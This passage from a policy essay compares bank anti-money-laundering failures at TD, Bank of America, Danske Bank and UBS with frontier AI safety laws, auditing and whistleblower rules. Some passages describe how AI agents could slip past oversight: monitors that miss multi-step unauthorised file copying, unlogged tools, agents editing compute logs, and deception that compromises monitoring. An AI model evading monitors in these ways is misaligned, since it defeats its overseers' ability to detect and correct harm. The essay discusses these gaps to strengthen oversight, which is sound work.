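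New York's requirements for the framework are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that does not comply with its own framework. New York requires a summary of risks from internal use every three months. California sets the same interval by default but lets the developer specify another reasonable one.

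Developers that sign the European code of practice commit to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable, according to *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site for the EU AI Act. Signatories accept in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) that this will often require measures at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their precautions work. A developer that does not sign may show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

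A regulator can penalise a bank for a programme that does not fit its risks, even if staff follow it fully. The European text is closer to this approach than the American state laws, which mainly hold a developer to whatever it wrote. Under those laws, a developer that describes its internal checks in general terms has less to comply with than a more candid competitor. TD would have passed a test of whether it followed its own policies on domestic ACH payments, because none of them promised to screen those payments.

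### Whether developers follow their frameworks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, but that it often remains unclear whether the companies follow them. Outsiders cannot see the work, and neither can many insiders, including directors and employees on other projects. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, which is evidence of intent but not yet of results.

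Other assessments have compared documents only with other documents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft of the European code with leading developers' public statements and collected the passages relevant to each measure. This method can show what a developer has never promised, but not whether it keeps the promises it has made. At TD, it would have found a written policy on most of the topics in the law. California's legislature was similarly cautious in SB 53, finding that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public.

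Some frameworks also let a developer do less without breaking its commitments. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. If a rival releases a dangerous model, such a commitment may weaken even though the developer has not edited its framework. One argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint does little good if the same capability is already available elsewhere. But a reader of the framework then cannot tell how much protection the developer is promising at any given time.

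The public will still have the least evidence about models that a developer uses only internally. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed the risk assessments for these models from SB 53's public disclosure rules. Developers instead send the state summaries, which are confidential.

### Where coverage can fail at an AI developer

Internal use is the most likely gap, because the most visible duties begin when a model reaches customers. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a powerful model to write its own software for eight months without having to publish a report on it. The developer's framework must describe a review before "extensive" internal use, but the law does not define "extensive". TD left a similar gap when it chose not to monitor transfers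 between its own accounts, and launderers used those transfers.

A series of small updates can change a model substantially without triggering a new assessment. Each developer decides when a model counts as substantially modified. If a developer required a new assessment only when an update raised the model's score on a test of hacking skill by more than 10 points, four updates of 6 points each would raise the score by 24 points without one. The developer could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last version it fully assessed, rather than with the previous release.

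Tests designed for single answers do not easily cover an agent that works for days. Each of the agent's steps may look harmless, as small Zelle payments did, while the whole sequence amounts to unauthorised copying of files. A monitor that reads one action at a time will miss the pattern. A monitor can also have no connection to one of the agent's tools, so the log omits the agent's work there. TD had no scenario that compared a customer's behaviour with that customer's past behaviour. The equivalent check for an agent would be a review of the complete record of a task.

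Staff and computing power for safety work can also fall behind as a developer grows. Suppose a developer employs 20 people to test models for dangerous capabilities and makes four major releases a year. Each release gets five person-years of testing. If the company grows to ten releases a year and keeps the same team, each gets two. The framework could stay the same, and the developer could still report that it had tested every model. Computing power can fall short in the same way, since thorough tests of an agent use machines that other teams need for training and serving customers. SB 53's ten topics don't include staffing or budget, although a developer could address both under internal governance.

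Under-resourcing is the TD failing that applies most directly to AI. It can happen at any growing firm where a control earns no revenue and managers are rewarded for keeping costs down. The public does not know whether any developer budgets for safety as TD budgeted for compliance, because the state laws do not require developers to disclose the figures.

The 92 percent figure is much harder to carry over, because AI has no settled unit of activity. Banks agree on what a transaction is, yet TD's coverage was still 8 percent by number and 26 percent by value. A hypothetical AI developer might monitor a billion customer conversations a year but none of the 2 million tasks that agents carry out inside the company. It would cover 99.8 percent of its activity by count, but only 60 percent by computing power if the internal tasks used 40 percent of the total. If only the internal agents could reach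 the model's weights, it would cover none of the activity that could lead to the weights being stolen. An AI law that required a single coverage percentage would give developers a reason to choose the unit that made their coverage look highest.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can avoid the problem of units by asking for a list of everything the developer runs and the controls that apply to each item. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible evidence into structural (such as public documents and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports), operational (staff interviews) and technical (monitoring systems and code). Their "minimalist" option uses structural evidence alone. TD would probably have done well under it, so a serious review has to go further and ask for at least the following:

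1. **An inventory.** It should list every frontier model in use, including internal and modified versions, with the settings in which each one runs. For each entry it should name the controls, the person responsible and the date of the last assessment.
2. **An independent total.** The reviewer should compare the inventory with records that the safety team does not keep, such as logs of computing use. TD could have found its gap years earlier by comparing the payments in its ledgers with those in its monitoring software.
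3. **A register of exclusions.** Some activities will not need monitoring. The developer should record each one with a reason, an approving manager and a date on which the exclusion expires, so that a temporary pause cannot last eleven years.
4. **Proof that each control can fire.** Someone should run a harmless test case through every setting in the inventory and confirm that an alert arrives. This takes little time and would have exposed the Zelle scenarios at once.
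5. **Resources next to growth.** Three years of figures for safety staff and computing power should sit beside the number of models, releases and agent tasks, together with any safety project that the developer postponed and why.

The OCC's order against TD contains two rules that an AI regulator could adapt. Before offering a new product, TD must assess its laundering risk and show that it has adequate controls, and for medium- and high-risk products it also needs the OCC's clearance. Before TD pays a dividend, its board must certify that the repairs to its anti-laundering programme have enough money and staff. A developer could commit to releasing no model that is missing from the inventory, and its directors could sign a yearly statement on safety resources. The signed statement might matter more, because directors would find it harder to say later that nobody had told them about a shortage.

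An inventory like this would be sensitive, because it would reveal unreleased models and show an attacker which systems nobody watches. Homewood and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as document rooms on the firm's premises and a log of every file a reviewer opens. A developer has good reason to insist on these precautions, but the risks justify controlling the reviewer's access, not leaving models off the list.

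## Getting warnings to people who must act on them

A control that covers the right activity still only produces a warning. Escalation means passing that warning to someone with the duty and power to act on it. At TD, most payments never triggered a warning. Bank of America's software raised alerts, but many about suspicious activity never reached an investigator. At Danske Bank's branch in Estonia, a senior employee wrote directly to headquarters, but the bank took about two more years to get rid of the customers concerned.

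### Bank of America's two orders

On December 23, 2024, the OCC (2024) announced a cease-and-desist order against Bank of America, the second largest bank in the United States, with about $2.7 trillion in assets. The order describes a "breakdown" in how the bank identified, evaluated and reported suspicious activity. The OCC found that the monitoring system lacked appropriate thresholds for when an alert should lead to an investigation, and that the bank had assigned too few resources to investigations. It also found faults in all five parts of the bank's AML programme: internal controls, the BSA officer's role, independent testing, training and customer checks. The OCC said the bank had made too little progress on a weakness in its customer checks that the OCC had already reported to it. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

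Much of the order is meant to move information upwards. The board had to appoint a compliance committee with a majority of outside directors. The BSA officer had to write quarterly progress reports, which went to the board and then to the OCC's examiner. The bank had to give directors and senior managers regular reports on any backlog. Staff had to record the key facts behind every decision not to file a suspicious activity report. The bank's outside consultants had to send their reports, including drafts, directly to the examiner so managers could not soften the findings first. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the bank's close work with the OCC over the past year "positions us well" to meet the order.

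On October 13, 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion, the third largest in its history. FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty but credited the $750 million that the OCC imposed for the same failures, so the two together cost the bank $1.2 billion. The OCC's penalty was the largest it had ever imposed. Another $11.6 million settled apparent breaches of sanctions.

*OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) restates OCC findings that go well beyond those of 2024. The bank had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. It had known for years that it was not escalating potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and had not corrected this. Its BSA officer and staff lacked sufficient expertise, and its auditors missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. After accepting the 2024 order, the bank completed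 few of the significant steps needed for an effective programme, and more than a year later it was still failing to escalate suspicious activity.

FinCEN found that Bank of America had reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026). More than $1 billion of that involved what the Treasury calls priority risks, including Chinese money laundering networks, fraud and possible laundering through trade near the southwest border. The true total is probably higher, because the bank must now pay for a review of old transactions, called a lookback, to find suspicious activity it never detected. According to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, the Treasury also found that the bank relied heavily on inquiries from law enforcement and warnings from other banks to identify suspicious activity,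 although banks are supposed to alert law enforcement themselves.

The bank admitted willful violations to FinCEN. Its spokesperson, Christa Robinson, said that "we are responsible for getting it right", and the bank said it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in its repairs. This does not flatly contradict the OCC's finding that it had completed few major steps, since a bank can spend heavily on work it has not finished. But measuring the repair plan by money spent would make it look healthy in both years, even though information about suspicious activity was still not reaching investigators.

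Politics may have influenced which late reports the government emphasised. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* notes that the Treasury framed the case in terms of cartels and national security, and that the penalty appears to be FinCEN's first against a bank under the current administration. Any such influence would affect the examples more than the central finding, because the OCC had already described the escalation failure in 2024, under the previous administration.

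### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. The business served thousands of customers based outside Estonia, many of them companies with hidden owners and links to Russia. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle investigated for the bank and published its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* in September 2018. The firm found that about €200 billion had passed through the accounts it examined between 2007 and 2015, and that a large part of the payments were suspicious.

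Headquarters received its first warnings in 2007, the year of the purchase. Estonia's financial regulator criticised the branch's customer checks, and Russia's central bank raised concerns through the Danish regulator that customers were evading taxes and laundering money. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move its Baltic operations onto the group's computer systems because of the cost. The branch kept its own systems, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian, so staff in Copenhagen could not easily see what the branch was doing.

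On December 27, 2013, Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading business, emailed managers in Copenhagen, including a member of the executive board. He said the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals and gave the example of a British partnership that had filed false accounts. Within weeks, the group's internal auditors went to Estonia and confirmed serious problems, including customers whose true owners the branch could not identify. Danske did not begin a full investigation of the customers and their payments. In June 2014, according to the law firm, the chief executive, Thomas Borgen, told the board that it would be unwise to leave the business quickly because that might significantly reduce its sale price. The branch closed the last of the accounts around the start of 2016.

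Danske opened its full investigation in 2017, after press reports. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. The Department of Justice said that by February 2014 the bank knew from its auditors, regulators and the whistleblower that some of these customers were engaged in highly suspicious and potentially criminal transactions. The guilty plea came 15 years after the regulators' warnings and almost nine years after Wilkinson's email.

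The 2018 report, which Danske commissioned, concluded that Borgen, the chairman and the board had not breached their legal obligations to the bank. If that conclusion is right, people who receive a warning may be able to pass it to a committee, ask for a further review and stay within the law while the payments continue.

### Alerts that never leave the software

Some warnings never reach a person. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, used the bank's alert software, which combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. From April 2020 to September 2024, Merrill investigated only groups that scored 20 or more, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. It kept this threshold even though its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to suspicious activity reports.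 TD, by contrast, had barely looked below its thresholds.

An invented example shows why a firm might do this. Suppose the software produces 10,000 groups a month, and investigators read the 1,500 that score 20 or more and file reports on 300. An analyst then samples 400 of the other 8,500 groups and finds that 8, or 2 percent, deserved a report. Even that low rate means the firm misses about 170 of the 470 reports it should file each month, or 36 percent. Reading all the lower groups would take nearly six times the current work. A manager could instead look for what the 8 cases had in common and lower the threshold only for groups that share it.

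Software can also close alerts before a person sees them. In 2026 the OCC acted against Community Federal Savings Bank, whose automated triage closed a very high percentage of alerts, including some that should have gone to a person, according to Willkie (2026). An AI developer would run the same risk if it used one model to monitor another and a second program to sort the flags. Automatic sorting is reasonable when there are millions of flags, but a person should review a random sample of the closed ones every week, and someone outside the monitoring team should see the results.

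### People who hear but cannot act

Other warnings reach a person who lacks the authority, money or knowledge to respond. To help prevent this, banking law requires banks to name a compliance officer. TD and Bank of America both had one, but TD's did not control the monitoring software, and the OCC found that Bank of America's lacked sufficient skills. The 2024 order therefore required Bank of America's board to maintain a qualified officer with "sufficient independence, authority, and resources", and to get the OCC's non-objection before appointing a successor.

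Understaffed investigators are in a similar position. They can send each case to the right place, but cases arrive faster than they can clear them. In practice, a person who receives a warning has authority only if they can stop the activity, or reach someone who can, before the harm occurs. At a bank, the power to freeze an account may be enough. At an AI developer, the equivalent powers would include suspending an internal agent, cutting off access to a model's weights and delaying a release. A safety team that can only write memos to the product team cannot fulfil its duty to act on warnings.

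### People who gain by not acting

Danske's managers had the authority to close the accounts, but the branch's foreign customers were its most profitable business, and a fast exit would have lowered the price of a sale. TD's executives likewise gained from holding costs down. In cases like these, more training or a clearer reporting line would change little, because the people who can act already have the warning.

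Regulators can fine individuals who fail to pass on warnings. The OCC (2025) listed a $7 million penalty against David Julian, Wells Fargo's former chief auditor, over a scandal in which the bank's staff opened accounts that customers never requested. The OCC faulted Julian for failing to escalate the misconduct adequately or to consider it in recommendations on incentive pay. The case did not involve money laundering, but the finding on pay applies to any firm. An auditor who reports a problem and then recommends full bonuses for the people who caused it takes away much of the report's force. The misconduct lasted until 2016, so the penalty came about nine years too late to influence anyone involved.

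This incentive is strong at AI developers because many of their employees hold shares. A safety warning that delays a release may reduce the pay of everyone who handles it, including the person who raised it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed the company to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the terms.

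### Whistleblower duties in the AI laws

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting certain concerns, or using a contract or policy to prevent the reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports made inside the company, to the employee's superiors or to other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and outside it, to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

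Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

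A channel of this kind would have put Wilkinson's email before Danske's directors by the end of March 2014. That might have saved some months, but the board discussed leaving the business that June anyway, and the last accounts stayed open for another year and a half. Quarterly reporting makes it harder for managers to keep a warning from directors, but it does not give the directors a reason to act on it.

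SB 53 also defines covered employees narrowly, including only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Wilkinson was a trader who came across the false accounts outside any compliance role. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a sales engineer who learns that a customer has removed a model's safeguards, or someone in finance who sees that the company has cancelled a security contract. Neither would clearly be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported illegal conduct, but much dangerous conduct in AI is legal.

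From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends the European Union's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers workers of every kind, including contractors and job applicants. It requires firms with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel and respond within three months, and it lets people go directly to the authorities. It is the stronger law for traders and contractors.

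### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026). The company described a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, but that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

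The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

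The public evidence does not establish who is right. A company that gives outsiders access to unreleased models needs rules about what its staff may share, and an employee can break those rules while working on safety. A company can also enforce them selectively against employees who cause trouble. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the messages, the policy as staff understood it, and records of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who had raised no concerns.

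Either way, the case exposes a gap in SB 53. The law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not include those assessors among the people to whom employees may safely report. If the dispute concerns only what the three researchers told METR, the law probably does not protect them, though it might if they had also raised the same concerns with superiors. A legislature could fix part of this by protecting good-faith communication with any assessor the developer has engaged, within agreed security rules.

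### Protection and rewards compared

| | US banks | AI developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees protected | All employees of an insured bank | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Protected recipients | Federal banking agencies and the attorney general | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues |
| Reward | 10 to 30 percent of penalties collected, if penalties exceed $1 million | None |
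| Named compliance officer | Required | Not required |

The bank column describes the main banking statute on retaliation and the reward programme that Congress created in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 and strengthened in 2022. SB 53 is better than the banking statute in one respect. It expressly protects an employee who tells only a superior, which matters because most people raise a problem inside the firm first.

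Limited evidence suggests that rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. In health care, where a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue and keep part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Rewards may not be the cause, since the comparison was not an experiment and health care fraud may be easier for employees to see. Of the employees the study could name, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Legal protection alone may therefore not be enough to persuade people to come forward.

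In 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority reported that they had found no empirical evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of disclosures. The American Securities and Exchange Commission has paid rewards since 2012. In its 2024 financial year it received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid about $255 million to 47 people. Those awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, so the figures do not give a success rate, but they do show that a reward programme needs staff who can sort a few valuable reports from many useless ones.

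Copying the banking formula would achieve little under the AI laws, because the penalties are too small. SB 53 caps a civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so an employee could earn at most $300,000 from one violation at 30 percent, and a single violation could never exceed the banking programme's $1 million threshold. The same formula applied to a $450 million penalty would pay between $45 million and $135 million. A researcher with valuable shares in a private AI company would probably not risk a career for $300,000. To make rewards work, a legislature would have to raise the penalties or pay fixed sums from a public fund.

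There are few frontier developers, and the teams that understand their most dangerous models are small, so it can be easy to tell who wrote a report. At first, a smaller step such as a secure channel to a government office whose staff understand the technology may matter more to people on those teams than money.

### Whether AI laws should name an officer

When a firm names a compliance officer, examiners have one person to question and employees have one person to report concerns to. If the officer writes to the board and nothing happens, the letter is evidence that the board was warned. The American AI laws require no such person, so it can be unclear whether the safety, security or product team is responsible for a warning. The European code of practice goes further by asking signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risk, but it is voluntary and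 does not require that a single person be accountable.

Appointing a compliance officer achieved little by itself at TD or Bank of America. An AI law could do better by also specifying the officer's powers: direct access to the board, a budget that the product side cannot cut alone, authority to suspend an internal system, and a right to notify the regulator without permission. It should also require the board to answer the officer's written warnings within a fixed time and to record its reasons if it rejects them. Under such a rule, Danske's directors would have had to record, under their own names, that they were keeping the accounts open because of the sale price.

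## Testing whether the controls work

Independent testing should find a broken control before a regulator or a criminal does, but it often fails to. Bank of America's auditors, for example, missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. In a 2026 order, FinCEN explains in unusual detail how testing failed at UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS. The firm took more than four years to make the repairs it had promised to its monitoring. During that time, its auditors approved a stopgap that did not work, and its monthly checks of the new system detected no faults. FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty, the largest ever against a broker under the BSA, and the firm admitted the facts.

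### The promise UBS made in 2018

From 2004, the monitoring software at UBS's brokerage did not capture who was on the other side of customers' foreign-currency wire transfers or which countries the money moved between. In December 2018 FinCEN fined the firm $14.5 million for this and other failures. UBS told FinCEN it expected to have a new automated system running by mid-2019.

Within weeks, senior executives knew the firm would miss that date. By September 2019 the internal forecast had slipped to early 2020, and the system went live in March 2021. UBS blamed data problems, a large number of alerts during calibration and limited sponsorship for the project within the group. It did not tell FinCEN about the delays. FinCEN learned of the failings only through an investigation it opened after a regulatory examination.

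While it waited, the firm relied on a manual report to check wires in customers' commodities accounts. Employees produced it in a dozen steps, querying four systems and pasting the results into a spreadsheet. In one run, nearly half the records lacked a valid account number. The firm ran the report at most once a quarter and covered almost all of 2019 in two runs. The president of UBS's American holding company insisted that the firm either stop these wires or check them monthly, but the firm did neither.

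The spreadsheet, which was supposed to flag any household with more than $300,000 of foreign currency wires in a month, also had a coding error. For about two years, the error caused it to undercount the totals and miss hundreds of transactions. Staff found the error in late 2020 but did not immediately check how many transactions had been missed. About two months later, after a question from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, the firm reviewed the missed transactions itself and filed no suspicious activity reports. One of the customers had an owner under investigation for money laundering, and FinCEN found that the UBS investigator had not meaningfully analyzed that customer's transactions in light of the news.

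Retail brokerage accounts had no stopgap. Some of their wires appeared in the manual report by accident, and investigators closed the resulting alerts as "generated in error" or outside the report's scope. No other control covered those wires, and nobody checked whether one did.

### Three checks that found no fault

UBS's internal auditors reviewed the monitoring programme in 2019 and 2020. Both times they noted that the firm needed the new system, but in the second report they wrongly concluded that the firm had "adequately implemented compensating controls" in the meantime. Compensating controls are temporary substitutes for controls that do not work. An internal slide deck from January 2019 had already described the manual report as "still not effective", and employees who worked with it called the data "incomplete and very messy". FinCEN does not explain how the auditors went wrong.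 They may have confirmed that the report existed and that someone read it, without checking its contents.

The firm's tests of the new system before launch were the next check to fail. UBS ran some data quality tests but did not trace wires from the originating payment systems to the monitoring software, a process called data lineage testing. It had connected the software to a partial feed of foreign currency wires instead of the complete end-of-day file. When the firm examined one month of data in early 2022, it found that more than 5 percent of the wires had never reached the software. Roughly another 12 percent had arrived without some information about the other party.

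The gap widened when the payment operations team shortened a label on certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and the monitoring system stopped receiving them. UBS also stored details of the other party separately from the wire, with no shared identifier, so the software had to match the two by comparing their contents. Rounding in an exchange rate could break the match.

After the launch, UBS produced monthly reports on the new system's performance, and none identified a problem. Such reports can show how the software handles the wires it receives, but not which wires never reach it. Until December 2022, the system also had no exception queue, a list of records the software could not process.

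No group at UBS was responsible for checking the data back to its source, though FinCEN names internal audit and the model risk team as two that might have done so. As a result, the payments team could change a label and the monitoring team could report that the system was working, without either team breaking its own rules.

UBS began to understand the problem around May 2022, after FinCEN, FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked repeatedly whether the new system was monitoring these wires. The gap lasted into the second quarter of 2023. By then the firm had failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign currency wires worth about $10.5 billion. It filed dozens of suspicious activity reports years late. One was incomplete because, after so long, the firm could no longer identify who had sent the money.

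### Where to draw the sample

Suppose a firm sends 10,000 wires in a month and 500 of them never reach its monitoring system. A tester who samples wires from that system will find none of the missing ones, even after checking all 9,500 that reached it.

A second tester draws a random sample of 60 wires from the payment records and looks up each one in the monitoring system. If 5 percent of wires are missing from that system, the probability that all 60 are there is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so the tester will find at least one missing wire about 95 percent of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the records is missing, a random sample of *n* will include at least one missing record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of finding one, the tester needs a sample of about 3/*p*, which is 300 for a gap of 1 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent. Finding no missing wires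 in a sample of 60 is therefore good evidence against a gap of 5 percent but weak evidence against a gap of 1 percent.

A sample of wires from inside the system would still have exposed the other fault at UBS, if the tester had checked the right field. About 12 percent of the wires were incomplete, so a sample of 60 would have included around seven with missing details.

Gaps also tend to cluster. FINRA found that the new tool missed about 33 percent of the wires in retail accounts approved for a particular kind of currency trade. A sample of eight wires from those accounts would have been enough for a 95 percent chance of finding a missed one. A tester should therefore divide the records into groups and sample each of them.

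UBS didn't need to sample, because its unmonitored wires averaged about 1,100 a month and a computer can compare two lists of that size in seconds. Sampling is useful when a person has to read and judge each case, but software can check whether every record arrived.

This lesson applies almost unchanged to AI developers. To check whether its monitor reads every task its agents perform, a developer should start from the records of the software that assigns jobs to machines, then look for each job in the monitor's log. Engineers often rename jobs and move them between systems, and any such change could remove tasks from the log, just as the new label removed wires at UBS.

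The AI developer's source records are easier to corrupt than a bank's, however. Another bank holds a matching record of each wire, and the accounts have to balance. A developer's computing logs have no matching outside record, and an agent with enough permissions might be able to edit them. The logs should be stored on a system that the agents cannot write to, or a comparison with them will prove little.

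### Reviewers who softened their findings

Regulators often order a bank in trouble to hire an outside reviewer. The bank usually chooses and pays the reviewer, who may hope for more work from it. New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, took action against three consulting firms over this arrangement between 2013 and 2015.

Standard Chartered's New York branch hired Deloitte's financial advisory business under a 2004 agreement with regulators over earlier anti-money-laundering failures. According to Fox Business' *Deloitte to pay $10 million to settle misconduct accusations*, the bank asked Deloitte to delete a recommendation from its draft report. The passage dealt with how banks could manipulate wire messages to evade money-laundering controls. A Deloitte partner agreed and explained in an email that the subject was too politically sensitive for both firms: "That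 is why I drafted the watered-down version."

Deloitte paid $10 million and accepted a one-year suspension from consulting for banks regulated by New York's Department of Financial Services. It had also shown Standard Chartered confidential information from other clients (Orrick, 2013). Investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money (Associated Press, *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting*, 2013). The harm was that the report regulators received left out a recommendation its writers had thought worth making. Benjamin Lawsky, who ran the department, said the consulting industry had at times shown a "stunning lack of independence" (The Irish Times, *Deloitte agrees to one-year suspension*).

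In 2014 the department reached a similar settlement with a consulting arm of PwC, which had altered a report on sanctions compliance at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ under pressure from the bank. PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension. In 2015 Promontory, a consultancy with many former regulators on its staff, settled over its reports on Standard Chartered, paying $15 million and staying out of such work for six months.

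Three cases do not show how often reviewers soften their findings, and the regulator found these because it obtained emails and drafts from the firms that it would not normally see. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence that payment affects what reviewers report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to change pollution audits at some factories. Instead of letting each factory choose and pay its auditor, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the regulator changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment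 alone.

FinCEN's 2026 terms for UBS limit the bank's influence over the consultant who reviews its programme. UBS still chooses and pays the consultant, but FinCEN can veto the choice. The consultant and its affiliates must not have worked on the relevant parts of the programme since the start of 2019. The consultant must test at the outset and again after UBS has made its repairs. FinCEN can add specific accounts to the sample and change the scope. It can also ask for drafts and working papers, which could show whether a partner at the consultancy had watered down a report.

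### Who will audit AI developers

Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result.

| | Reviewer of UBS's programme | Auditor under the Illinois Act |
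|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | UBS, subject to FinCEN's veto | The developer |
| Who pays | UBS | The developer |
| Ties that disqualify | Work on the relevant parts of the programme since January 2019 | A financial interest in either direction |
| What the regulator receives | The full report, and drafts on request | A redacted report |
| Second test after repairs | Yes | None before the next annual audit |

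The Act does not define "financial interest". The term plainly covers owning shares in the developer, but may not cover selling it consulting services. The Act also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, or auditors' staff to wait before taking a job at a developer.

Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly entitle auditors to interview staff or run tests on a model, and a developer could argue that neither counts as "materials". Access to staff can matter, as it did at UBS, where the people who had to produce the manual report provided the best evidence against it.

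The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power. The Act does not define "internal controls". The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, but no such standards exist yet for frontier AI. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". That is fair for 2026, but the legislature left about 18 months to create one, and a fixed date may draw firms into the market.

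A more serious gap is that the audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in the next section, so an auditor would look at the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents but need not check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

The developer also decides what to redact before the report reaches the public or the state. It must describe and justify each redaction, and may redact only for reasons such as trade secrets, security or public safety. Officials who ask for the report still get a redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some. But it does not entitle officials to an unredacted report, and a regulator without that right could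 not have caught Deloitte.

The largest penalty for skipping the audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The maximum first penalty is about what a thorough audit might cost.

### How much an audit can establish

The cost estimate comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence a reader may place in an auditor's conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who wrote it, stress that the figures are very uncertain. Some of them work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates to carry out the audits.

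| Level | Time and access | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; internal records, interviews, partial access to models' inner workings | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
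| 3. High | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best that current practice achieves, and they cite METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as an early example. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and think the top two are not yet feasible. Illinois does not specify a level, so a developer could meet the duty with an auditor who spends three weeks reviewing documents, if that counts as following "best practices".

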